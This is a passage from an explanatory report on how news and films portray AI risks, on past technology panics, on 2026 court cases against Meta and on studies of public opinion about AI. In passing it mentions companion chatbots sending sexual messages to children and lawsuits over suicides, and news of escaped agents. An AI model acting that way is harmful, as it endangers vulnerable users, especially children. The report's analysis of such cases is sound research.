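Horror stories don't seem to have dominated either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers 27 countries and uses a different set of categories. Societal risks received the most coverage, while existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of only environmental ones. This counts somewhat against the distraction claim, which assumes that stories of catastrophe take up a large share of attention. The researchers counted articles, though, and one front-page story about extinction may reach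 more people than ten short reports on biased software.

American news outlets describe AI risks differently depending on their politics. Outlets with a strong right-wing bias covered misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% at strongly left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets often warned that governments would use AI to silence conservatives, while the left-wing outlets often warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. On failures of AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to discuss extinction or loss of control over civilization, and left-wing outlets tended to discuss unreliable products with weak safeguards. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human relationships, so both of the narratives in dispute may reach conservative readers more often. The evidence for these differences in content consists of examples rather than counts,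 and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from strongly right-wing outlets.

The tone of AI coverage differs by region. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 articles from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI and 4,000 were for comparison. They used two language models to identify each article's moral, the lesson a reader might take from it. In North America the morals more often involved risk, skepticism, greed and exploitation, and less often progress or cooperation. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral.

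But North American newspapers also take a more negative tone on other subjects. The models rated about 33% of their AI articles and about 41% of their comparison articles as negative. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of AI articles and 15% to 25% of comparison articles were negative. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's overall tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. Most of the extra caution in American and Canadian coverage of AI therefore seems to go along with a general tendency toward negative coverage.

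The adjustment for negative tone may go too far. If an editor is especially worried about AI and commissions an alarming article about it, the article will be both cautionary and negative. Adjusting for its tone then removes some of the concern that the researchers want to measure. The comparison articles are more convincing evidence against the idea that the press has singled AI out for alarm, because they show that North American papers are gloomier than others by about the same amount on other subjects as on AI.

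These samples all end in 2024. Piper and Pearman's ends on 9 September, before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, and the other two end in October. None includes coverage of the Raine case, the states' lawsuits or the break-in at Hugging Face. The share of articles about companions and escaped agents has probably grown since then, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

They also don't count how often reporters call a chatbot a predator or describe its messages as grooming. The 9.3% is a poor substitute because the category includes doctors who trust AI too readily, and a story about sexual messages to a child could fall under toxic content instead. To measure the spread of the predator narrative, researchers would have to record who appears as the villain in each chatbot article from before and after Garcia's lawsuit. They could then compare the harms in those articles with the ones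 children report in surveys.

### What people fear

Pew's 2026 survey results don't fit well with the idea that the news sets the public's fears about AI, since people would then worry most about the risks that get the most coverage. In the survey, 71% of American adults expected wider use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Yet privacy and security was the second least covered category in the six-country study.

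People have other reasons to worry about their data. Gottfried and colleagues note that Americans were concerned about it long before chatbots, and many will have had a password stolen or received a letter about a breach. The fear also has some basis in how people use chatbots. In the Australian survey, 32% of the children who had used a chatbot had given it personal or potentially sensitive information, such as photographs or secrets. That is more than had seen any of the harmful behavior the researchers asked about, but a child uploading a photograph is much less newsworthy than a child falling in love with a chatbot.

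The comparison is limited because the articles date from 2022 to 2024 and the poll from 2026. Pew also asked people directly about data security, so the 71% measures concern, not how readily the issue comes to mind.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the fear either. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but younger people are also the most pessimistic. Among adults under 30, 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Younger people may have seen more frightening stories online, worried about finding work, or used chatbots enough to dislike some of what they found.

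## What earlier scares about media and technology show

People who call the alarm over chatbots a panic often argue from history. Freethink, for example, compared Megan Garcia's lawsuit with failed suits against heavy metal musicians. Similar complaints predate recorded music. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* cites Socrates, who expected writing to make young people forgetful, and the Swiss scholar Gessner, who complained in 1565 about the flood of information from the printing press. *Social media and moral panics* gives the further examples of pinball machines and "penny dreadfuls," the cheap crime serials of Victorian Britain.

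Four American scares are recent enough, and similar enough, to compare with the alarm over chatbots in detail.

| Scare | Trigger | Claimed danger | Evidence at the time | Response | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and horror comics, 1948–54 | Postwar worry about juvenile crime | Comics teach children to be violent | A psychiatrist's case histories | Senate hearings and an industry code | The psychiatrist had distorted his cases |
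| Dungeons & Dragons, from 1979 | A student's disappearance, then a teenager's suicide | Players confuse the game with reality and kill themselves or others | Lists of deaths among players | School bans and calls for warning labels | A small study found players no more suicidal than other students |
| "Cyberporn," 1995 | A *Time* cover story | Pornography fills the internet | A student's study, mostly of paid adult services | A federal ban, which the Supreme Court struck down | The headline figure misled, but many children did come across pornography |
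| Online predators, from about 2005 | Television stings and assaults linked to MySpace | Disguised strangers trace children through their profiles and abduct them | News reports of individual crimes | A bill to restrict such sites in schools, and warnings to parents | The crimes were real, but most offenders neither hid their age nor used force |

### Comics, Dungeons & Dragons and cyberporn

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, noticed that many of the troubled children he treated read comics. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued that crime and horror comics were making children delinquent. But the great majority of American children read comics, so he would have found many readers in almost any group of children, and he had no comparison group. After Senate hearings that year, publishers adopted a code that banned the words "horror" and "terror" from comic titles.

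Carol Tilley, who studies the history of children's reading, went through Wertham's case notes after the Library of Congress opened them in 2010. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she showed that he had altered quotations, merged statements from different young people and left out other troubles in their lives. Her discovery discredits his evidence and removes the main reason people had for believing that comics caused a crime wave, though it doesn't prove that no comic ever harmed a child.

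The fear of Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out a fantasy adventure together, began with a mistaken theory about a missing student. In August 1979 a 16-year-old disappeared from Michigan State University, and a private detective suggested that he had got lost in the steam tunnels under the campus while playing the game. Newspapers spread the theory, but the boy had left for personal reasons and turned up in Louisiana weeks later. Patricia Pulling's teenage son died by suicide in 1982, and she blamed a curse placed on his character during a game at school. She founded a campaign group that collected cases of players who had killed themselves or someone else.

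Campaigners' lists of suicides among Dungeons & Dragons players looked alarming because they left out how many people played. If 3 million young people played, and 10 in every 100,000 young people died by suicide each year, about 300 players would die by suicide each year even if the game had no effect. A list of a few dozen deaths over several years therefore couldn't show that the game was dangerous. It couldn't show that the game was safe either, because the campaigners had no way to find every case. Carter and Lester (1998), in *Personalities of Players of Dungeons and Dragons*, compared a small group of players with other students and found no more depression or suicidal thinking among the players.

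Lists of deaths among chatbot users have the same weakness. But researchers can read saved chatbot conversations, whereas nobody recorded what players said around a table in 1982.

The cyberporn scare centered on a statistic *Time* published in July 1995, that 83.5% of the pictures in certain newsgroups on Usenet, an early system of online discussion boards, were pornographic. The figure came from Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The *Time* article also reported that pornographic image files made up about 3% of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up about 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplied together, these shares suggest that such files were roughly a third of 1% of internet traffic. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University pointed out that most of Rimm's material came from private adult bulletin boards, which children would have had trouble joining.

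Support for the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which banned "indecent" material where children might see it, predated the *Time* cover. The Senate had voted for the ban by 84 to 16 in June 1995, before the cover appeared. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 but left another part of the act, Section 230, in place.

The worry was better supported than the number. In national surveys by the University of New Hampshire, the share of internet users aged 10 to 17 who had come across unwanted sexual pictures online in the past year rose from 25% in 2000 to 34% in 2005.

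### The predator on MySpace

The next scare made "online predator" a household phrase and led parents to think of grooming as something that happens online. From 2004, the NBC program *To Catch a Predator* used adults posing as young teenagers to lure men to a house full of cameras. MySpace, a site where users made profiles and wrote to one another, became popular with teenagers soon afterwards. Federal agents warned that predators used such sites as "victim directories." In June 2006, a Texas girl and her mother sued MySpace for $30 million over an alleged assault by a 19-year-old the girl had met there. In July, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries with certain federal subsidies restrict access to social networking sites, but the Senate never passed the bill.

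Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues (2008), in *Online “Predators” and Their Victims*, compared this picture with evidence from young people and the police. They used two telephone surveys, from 2000 and 2005, that together covered about 3,000 internet users aged 10 to 17. They also asked 2,576 law enforcement agencies about arrests made between July 2000 and June 2001 for internet-related sex crimes against minors, then interviewed investigators about individual cases. Of the 612 completed interviews, 129 concerned crimes where the offender had met the victim online.

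In those 129 cases, the typical offender was a man who got to know a teenager in a chatroom and did not hide that he was an adult. Only 5% of offenders pretended to be teenagers, and 5% used threats or violence. None abducted a victim by force, although about a quarter of the cases began with a missing-person report because victims had run away to the offender or lied about where they were going. Almost all the victims were between 13 and 17. Many said they loved the offender, and 73% of those abused in person met the offender more than once. Wolak and colleagues compare the pattern to statutory rape, in which an adult has sex with someone too young to consent. They consider it a serious problem but different from the one described in the news.

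Prevention advice focused on the problem in the news. Parents were told to supervise the computer, and children were told to keep their names, schools and photographs off the internet. Yet more than half of the young people surveyed in 2005 had posted such details, and posting them was not by itself linked to sexual approaches. Only 5% had talked about sex with strangers online, which was linked to the more aggressive approaches.

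The advice also included telling an adult about anything online that made a child uncomfortable, which is little help to a 14-year-old who believes she is in love. Teenagers with a history of abuse and boys who were gay or unsure of their sexuality seemed especially vulnerable, and some might not have trusted their parents enough to discuss it. The stereotype of a violent stranger could also keep victims from seeing that a patient, affectionate adult was committing a crime. Wolak and colleagues wanted teenagers to get frank advice directly about how some adults exploit romantic and sexual feelings and why the adult is always at fault.

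Arrests are an imperfect guide to crime. Victims who think they are in a relationship rarely go to the police, so force may be even less common than the 5% suggests. An offender who disguises himself well may avoid arrest, so deception may be more common than arrests suggest. The arrests also predated MySpace. In over 400 police interviews from 2007, the researchers found no case of an offender using a social networking profile to stalk and abduct a child. They still advised caution because so little research existed.

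They also questioned whether there was an epidemic. Police made an estimated 500 arrests a year for sex crimes that began online, equal to about 7% of arrests for statutory rape. Confirmed cases of child sexual abuse fell by 51% between 1990 and 2005, as the internet spread. Online crimes may have been growing from a low base, but the internet had not produced a visible rise in abuse overall.

### Why research starts again with each device

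The psychologist Amy Orben thinks that scares like these follow a pattern, and that researchers are part of it. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she compares their work to the punishment of Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolls back down. One of her examples is a 1941 study by the pediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films. The cycle has four stages:

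1. **Panic creation:** a new technology becomes popular with young people, and adults start to worry about its effects.
2. **Political outsourcing:** politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. **Wheel reinvention:** scientists start with basic questions, such as whether heavy users are unhappier, because they have no theory or methods to carry over from the last technology.
4. **No progress, new panic:** good evidence takes years, so it comes too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has drawn away the attention and the money.

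Orben thinks researchers start over with each new technology because they organize their work around devices. Research on "the effects of television" reveals little about smartphones, whereas research on what happens when a lonely child forms a one-sided attachment could apply to both radio hosts and chatbots. Following the same children also takes several years, which is longer than politicians are usually willing to wait.

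Research on companion chatbots already looks like Orben's third stage. Surveys use different definitions of a companion, and the trial McLean cites did not establish whether heavy use causes loneliness.

The New Hampshire team had to reconstruct conversations by asking police officers about them, whereas companies such as OpenAI have records of the conversations, so the obstacle now is getting access. If outside researchers could study those records with proper protection for users' privacy, they might get answers before the next device arrives. Orben's theory would not help much if a company refused access.

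Her cycle describes how people respond to a technology. That response would look the same whether or not the technology was harmful, so a politician who cites the cycle to show that chatbots are safe has misunderstood it.

### Whether past panics predict this one

Lists of past panics leave out the alarms that proved correct. This weakens the simplest argument from history, that adults were wrong about comics and Dungeons & Dragons and so are probably wrong about chatbots. Suppose there were 20 alarms about products for children, and ten turned out to be right. People would remember those ten as public health and call only the mistaken ones panics. Anyone who then looked up "past panics" would find only mistaken alarms, and would learn nothing about the odds that the next one is right.

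Some warnings about media have held up. Several European cities banned Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself, for fear that readers would imitate him. In *Association Between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled modern studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. The evidence on fiction is weaker, but their result supports the general fear that words alone can endanger someone who is already vulnerable. That fear is central to the lawsuits over chatbots.

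The four scares in the table differ in how well founded they were. Later research gave little support to the fears about comics and Dungeons & Dragons. But children did come across pornography online, and adults did use the internet to seduce teenagers. In those two cases the danger was real, but the public misjudged its size or form.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, makes a broader version of the argument, citing research that technologies from early portable cameras to drones went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them. It suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way. Even if they do, acceptance isn't evidence of safety. People could have stopped worrying about cameras because cameras proved harmless, because laws and manners changed, or because they got used to having less privacy.

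More usefully, the paper also points out that many real concerns about AI are not new moral problems, since blackmail with a fake video is still blackmail. That supports the parents who say sexual messages to a child are wrong whatever later research finds.

Unfamiliarity may explain some of the fear. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Non-users may exaggerate the danger, or users may stop noticing it. The pessimism Pew found among young adults doesn't fit this pattern well, although Pew asked about AI's effect on society rather than on children.

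The old scares are more useful for spotting bad evidence than for judging whether a new alarm is true. Wertham had no comparison group, Pulling's lists left out the number of players, and Rimm's 83.5%, which *Time* reported, described only a small part of the internet. Readers can check claims about chatbots for the same faults. For example, the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s inflated figure for companion bots has much the same fault as Rimm's.

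### What the Meta cases established

Social media is the hardest case for anyone arguing from history, because people still disagree, as Haidt and Freethink do, about whether the alarm over it was a panic. In 2026, American courts dealt with several cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and each outcome established something different.

In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The 75,000 is therefore the number of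 young users Meta misled, which could include some who were not harmed.

The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard the state's other claim without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, in this case a youth mental health crisis and the sexual exploitation of children. This finding about harm is the strongest official support so far for the warnings about social media.

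It is not the same as scientific agreement. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid called their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including internal documents and testimony from clinicians and schools. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Ward used a 2023 survey of students and adjusted for the other influences it recorded. That adjustment can't fully rule out that unhappy teenagers spend more time online, although Ward also drew on other research.

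The legal test for a cause was also looser than a scientist's might be. Under the jury instruction that guided the court, a cause must be a significant link but need not be the only explanation for a harm. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame and that Meta's platforms had benefits.

A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, bringing the total in the case to $942 million, and to make changes, including limits on how its chatbots interact with children, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). He refused to make the company redesign its recommendation algorithms, PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. Meta said it would appeal.

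The largest sum comes from the case with the weakest finding. On 26 August, Meta settled with nearly every state in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026) puts the payments at about $12.2 billion, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. The center, a law firm that sues Meta on behalf of families, has no reason to play down the result, yet it says the settlement is not an admission of liability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion because it includes a separate agreement with Texas.

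The judge approved the multistate deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, but no jury decided whether the states were right. Meta had a strong reason to settle either way. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely or impossible, Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The product changes listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift.

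Two other results are easy to confuse with these. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in March against Meta and YouTube in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, and that Meta has appealed. In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deception about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That order isn't evidence about teenagers' mental health.

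These cases make the alarm over social media better founded than the one over Dungeons & Dragons. A judge heard weeks of evidence from both sides and found real harm. But the ruling faces an appeal, and researchers still dispute how much social media has contributed to the decline in teenagers' mental health. Haidt's claim that society waited too long is stronger than it was in 2025, but not settled.

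### When the software writes the messages

Instagram played a more active role than MySpace, which carried messages that people wrote. The New Mexico court found that Instagram's recommendation systems suggested children's accounts to adult predators when they predicted that this would increase engagement. In an internal document from June 2019, Meta reported that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Wolak and colleagues had good grounds in 2008 for writing that social networking sites did not appear to have increased the risk from online molesters. But their conclusion applied to the sites of the time, and a product can become more dangerous after researchers have studied it.

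A chatbot writes the messages itself, so some of the old reassurance no longer applies. Each crime in the New Hampshire study required an adult with time to spend on one teenager, so the number of offenders limited the number of victims. A chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, and a single fault may affect every child who uses it. Fixing that fault may also protect all of them, which was never possible with human offenders.

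The danger from chatbots also develops differently from the danger from online predators. Wolak and colleagues suggested that the internet might give teenagers some protection, because moving from messages to a meeting takes time, and the victim or the offender may reconsider. A chatbot can't meet and assault the person it messages, but when the messages themselves do the harm, there is no such delay.

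Responsibility moves from the user to the company. Police could arrest a man who abused a girl he met on MySpace, but the Texas family's suit against the site failed because Section 230 protected it. New Mexico avoided that protection by suing over Meta's own conduct and design, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's summary of the case. Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to that protection because their own software produces the words.

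The study's findings about victims apply to chatbots better than its findings about offenders. Most of the teenagers knew they were talking to an adult, and children who use companion chatbots generally know they are talking to a program. Warnings about disguise will therefore miss many of them, as warnings about adults posing as teenagers did. The risk comes from their attachment to the chatbot, and a child who values that attachment has a reason to keep it secret. Troubled and isolated teenagers were the most vulnerable then, and the cases of the bullied British boy and others suggest the same may be true now.

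Advice based on the study would therefore go to teenagers as well as parents. It would explain how flattery and secrecy work, and that a sexual reply is the company's fault even if the child started the conversation. It would also avoid portraying the chatbot as a monster, just as Wolak and colleagues advised against emphasizing violence and deception. A boy who has heard only about menacing chatbots has no reason to be wary of one that begins by thanking him for his trust, as the British boy's did. Similarly, a law written for the most frightening cases could miss the more common ones.

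## Whether films and frightening language change opinions about AI

Films have given people, including many who never watched them, a vivid picture of an AI disaster. It is much less clear that this picture changes what they think of real AI. In most experiments so far, frightening labels and images made little difference by themselves, while frightening facts and arguments changed opinions, at least while participants were filling in the questionnaire.

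### Killers, seducers and a doll

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about intelligent machines, went through some 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for a paper in 2019. They sorted the stories into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- **Longer life**, and the loss of our humanity in pursuit of it.
- **Ease**, and becoming obsolete once machines do all the work.
- **Gratification**, and growing apart from one another because machines satisfy our desires.
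- **Dominance** over enemies, and an uprising by the machines that provided it.

*The Terminator* (1984), in which the military network Skynet rebels, is about dominance and uprising. *Ex Machina* (2014) is closer to the third pair. Ava, a captive robot, wins the affection of a young programmer and then escapes, leaving him locked inside. In *M3GAN* (2022), a toy designer gives her orphaned niece a robot doll. The doll comforts the girl and keeps her company, then starts killing anyone who upsets her.

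Skynet has no interest in anyone's feelings, whereas Ava and M3GAN are dangerous because someone grows attached to them. This difference matters for chatbots. Ava's and M3GAN's stories overlap with the predator narrative, although *M3GAN* ends as ordinary horror, with the doll attacking its maker. Researchers have mostly tested how stories about killers like Skynet affect opinions.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues report in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) that only 19% of Americans in a 2016 CBS News poll said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. They also describe a British survey in which Cave and colleagues presented eight common stories about AI, most of which caused more concern than excitement. The British survey shows how people feel about stories described to them, but not whether those stories affected their views of AI.

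### Two theories of influence

Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the 1960s onward, holds that people who watch a great deal of television gradually come to think the world resembles what they see on it. A heavy viewer of crime dramas, for example, may overestimate the chance of being attacked. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. If it holds for AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about the technology from people who watch little, and one more film should have little effect.

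Narrative transportation is the experience of being absorbed in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who made the idea prominent in 2000, argued that absorbed readers are less inclined to dispute what they are reading. For example, a viewer wondering whether Ava is sincere in *Ex Machina* may question the film's portrayal of AI less than they would question an opinion column on the subject. According to this theory, a single film could change a person's mind, but a label or a still picture probably couldn't, because neither tells a story.

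Cultivation theory is particularly hard to apply to AI because science fiction doesn't portray AI consistently. The same viewer may have seen the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the kindly android Data in *Star Trek*.

### The "killer robots" label

The earliest tests concerned weapons. In 2013 a group of organizations began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Critics accused it of using a science fiction label to scare people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this by surveying 1,000 Americans, asking half about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons," and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. The wording made almost no difference, and the small difference she found was within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40%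 were strongly opposed.

A reader of the blog raised the opposite worry, that a comic-book label would make a serious issue easy to belittle, which is a version of the discredit claim. Carpenter replied that she had wondered about that too, but that the label seemed to have no effect either way.

In 2018 she and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis, which they summarize on the political science site Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans was given a list of hit films and series, several with killer robots, and said which they had seen. Half answered the film question before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterward. Again the label had no significant effect, and neither did the reminder of the films. The two write-ups may rest on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

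The exception was a small group of devoted fans. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most avid of them were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The first result is only a correlation, since people who dislike the idea of armed machines may enjoy films about them. The second is better evidence that films matter, because fans were randomly assigned to be reminded of films first. But it comes from a small part of the sample, so it is more likely to be a fluke.

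Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear autonomous weapons mainly because of what the weapons would do. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. This is reasonable evidence, though people do not always know where their fears come from.

### Pictures, news and science fiction fans

Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used an experiment within a national American survey to test how pictures and short texts affect opinions about AI. Some people read a text that presented AI as a source of social progress, while others read one that presented it as a Pandora's box, a technology whose harms nobody can contain once it is released. The pictures showed virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, and some people saw no picture. Everyone then gave an opinion on developing, funding and banning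 AI.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that the text people read changed their opinions, with more support for AI among those who read about progress. The pictures had no effect by themselves but may have mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest among people who got the Pandora's box text with a menacing film AI such as Skynet or Ultron, and highest among those who got the progress text with a friendly robot. A Terminator picture could therefore slightly strengthen the effect of an alarming article, but it may do nothing above a calm one.

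*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey to test cultivation, the theory that long-term media exposure shapes people's beliefs about the world. The researchers interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They began by asking for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computer." Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

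People's answers were gloomier than the news. Thirteen percent described AI as a Pandora's box and 9% as social progress, whereas 55% of stories in major American news coverage from the same months presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. Films don't appear to explain the difference, because people who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it but no more likely than others to give a Pandora's box answer.

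Watching it also didn't predict whether people supported AI, or whether their support changed between the two interviews, but following technology news did. On a five-point scale, support among people who followed technology news almost every day moved about a third of a point further in AI's favor than support among people who seldom did. Interviewing the same people twice is better than comparing viewers with nonviewers once, because it shows whose opinions changed afterward. It still can't rule out that some other difference between these people, such as an existing enthusiasm for gadgets, explains the change.

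Brewer and colleagues also looked at combinations of habits, with mixed results. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive of AI than people who never watched it (2.89 against 2.30, on a scale from 0 to 4). But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family were much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). The researchers suggest that menacing machines may be more interesting to talk about than helpful ones, but they didn't ask what people had talked about. All the combinations together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's later opinions, so they are mainly leads for further research.

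A later survey suggests why it is hard to find a simple link between films and fear. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 American adults in December 2022 about programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. A poll that asked only about support or only about these harms would have missed this mix of views.

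### A whole film

Narrative transportation requires a story, so a label or a picture is a poor test of it. In the mid-2010s, Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films. One was *Robot & Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his care robot. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about a would-be time traveler and has no robots. Both groups found their film equally absorbing. They then answered questions about care robots on five-point scales, and answered most of them again about two weeks later.

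This experiment did not find that watching a film about a friendly robot makes people want one. Students who watched *Robot & Frank* were only 0.16 points more willing to use a robot, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.54). After two weeks, the difference was 0.12 points.

The film did give students a clearer picture of such a robot and what it might do. Their scores for this were one point higher than the other group's, and still 0.97 points higher two weeks later. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their own values, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues therefore report that the film indirectly raised willingness by about 0.30 points.

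The researchers assigned students to films at random, so the film very probably caused the clearer idea. The later steps in the indirect effect are less certain because they are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and a student who already liked robots might score high on all of them. The overall effect was also smaller than the indirect one, which suggests that something may have partly offset the indirect effect. As Appel and colleagues acknowledge, understanding a new technology better can also put people off it. With only 56 students, the study might have missed a modest overall effect.

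The result also doesn't fit the simplest version of transportation theory, since students who were more absorbed in the film didn't respond to it more strongly. And because *Robot & Frank* is a gentle comedy, we can't infer from its effects how *M3GAN* affects parents.

The best-known precedent for a frightening film with a huge audience is about nuclear weapons rather than AI. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched the American network ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and the slow deaths of the survivors. Research from the time broadly suggests that the film made viewers think about nuclear war more and feel worse about it, but changed their opinions on arms policy much less. Viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't show whether more missiles or fewer would prevent one.

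President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, a few weeks before it aired in 1983, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." He concluded that the country must keep a deterrent and make sure such a war never happened, which both supporters and opponents of his arms buildup could cite in their favor. Some people credit the film with his later interest in arms control, but that is hard to establish because Soviet leadership changed and much else happened before he signed a treaty in 1987. Still, a film can matter politically by affecting one powerful viewer, an effect that opinion polls would not detect.

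### What students in Budapest could imagine

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what futures with AI people could imagine, whereas surveys usually ask whether people like or fear AI. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

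Students easily described bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. Students hoped for better health care or less housework, and many described something like a smarter version of the home they already had. This is a modest form of Cave and Dihal's hope of ease. Only a few could name a film that helped them picture a good future. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the good and bad futures an "imagination gap."

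Films reached people who hadn't watched them. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it before anyone brought it up. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This is a problem for every survey that compares viewers with nonviewers, because if nonviewers have absorbed the plot from jokes and memes, the two groups may look alike even though the films affected both.

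Very few students treated the films as forecasts. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and the rest thought it exaggerated something real. One said the films all had "a little bit of truth in them" but were "terribly amplified." Students who thought a film-like disaster possible usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. A few became more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

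The different questions help explain why the interviewees thought of films, while hardly anyone in the American survey named *The Terminator*. Brewer and colleagues asked survey respondents about AI in general, and the most common answer was "robots," followed by "computer." Vicsek and Pinter asked interviewees about a very negative future. People seem to draw on films to answer that particular question, which is different from films shaping their everyday opinions of the technology.

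By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by algorithms. Some thought chatbots had made the films more plausible, while others thought using one showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, and much else had changed in between, so experience with chatbots is a likely explanation for the shift but not a proven one.

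Vicsek and Pinter suggest that the imagination gap could weaken public debate, because people who can't picture a good future have nothing to aim for. They also suggest that people may dismiss real dangers that resemble film plots. Both ideas are plausible, but the interviews didn't measure either. Films also may not cause the gap. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than contentment, and one student said that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people who grew up without these stories, and they would be hard to find.

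### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Critics of AI coverage often argue that saying a model "thinks" or "decides" encourages people to see a mind in the machine. Researchers at New York University and Boston University tested this claim in a 2026 paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analyzed answers from 815 Americans without a background in computer science, who had each read one of five packets of articles, seven or eight pages long.

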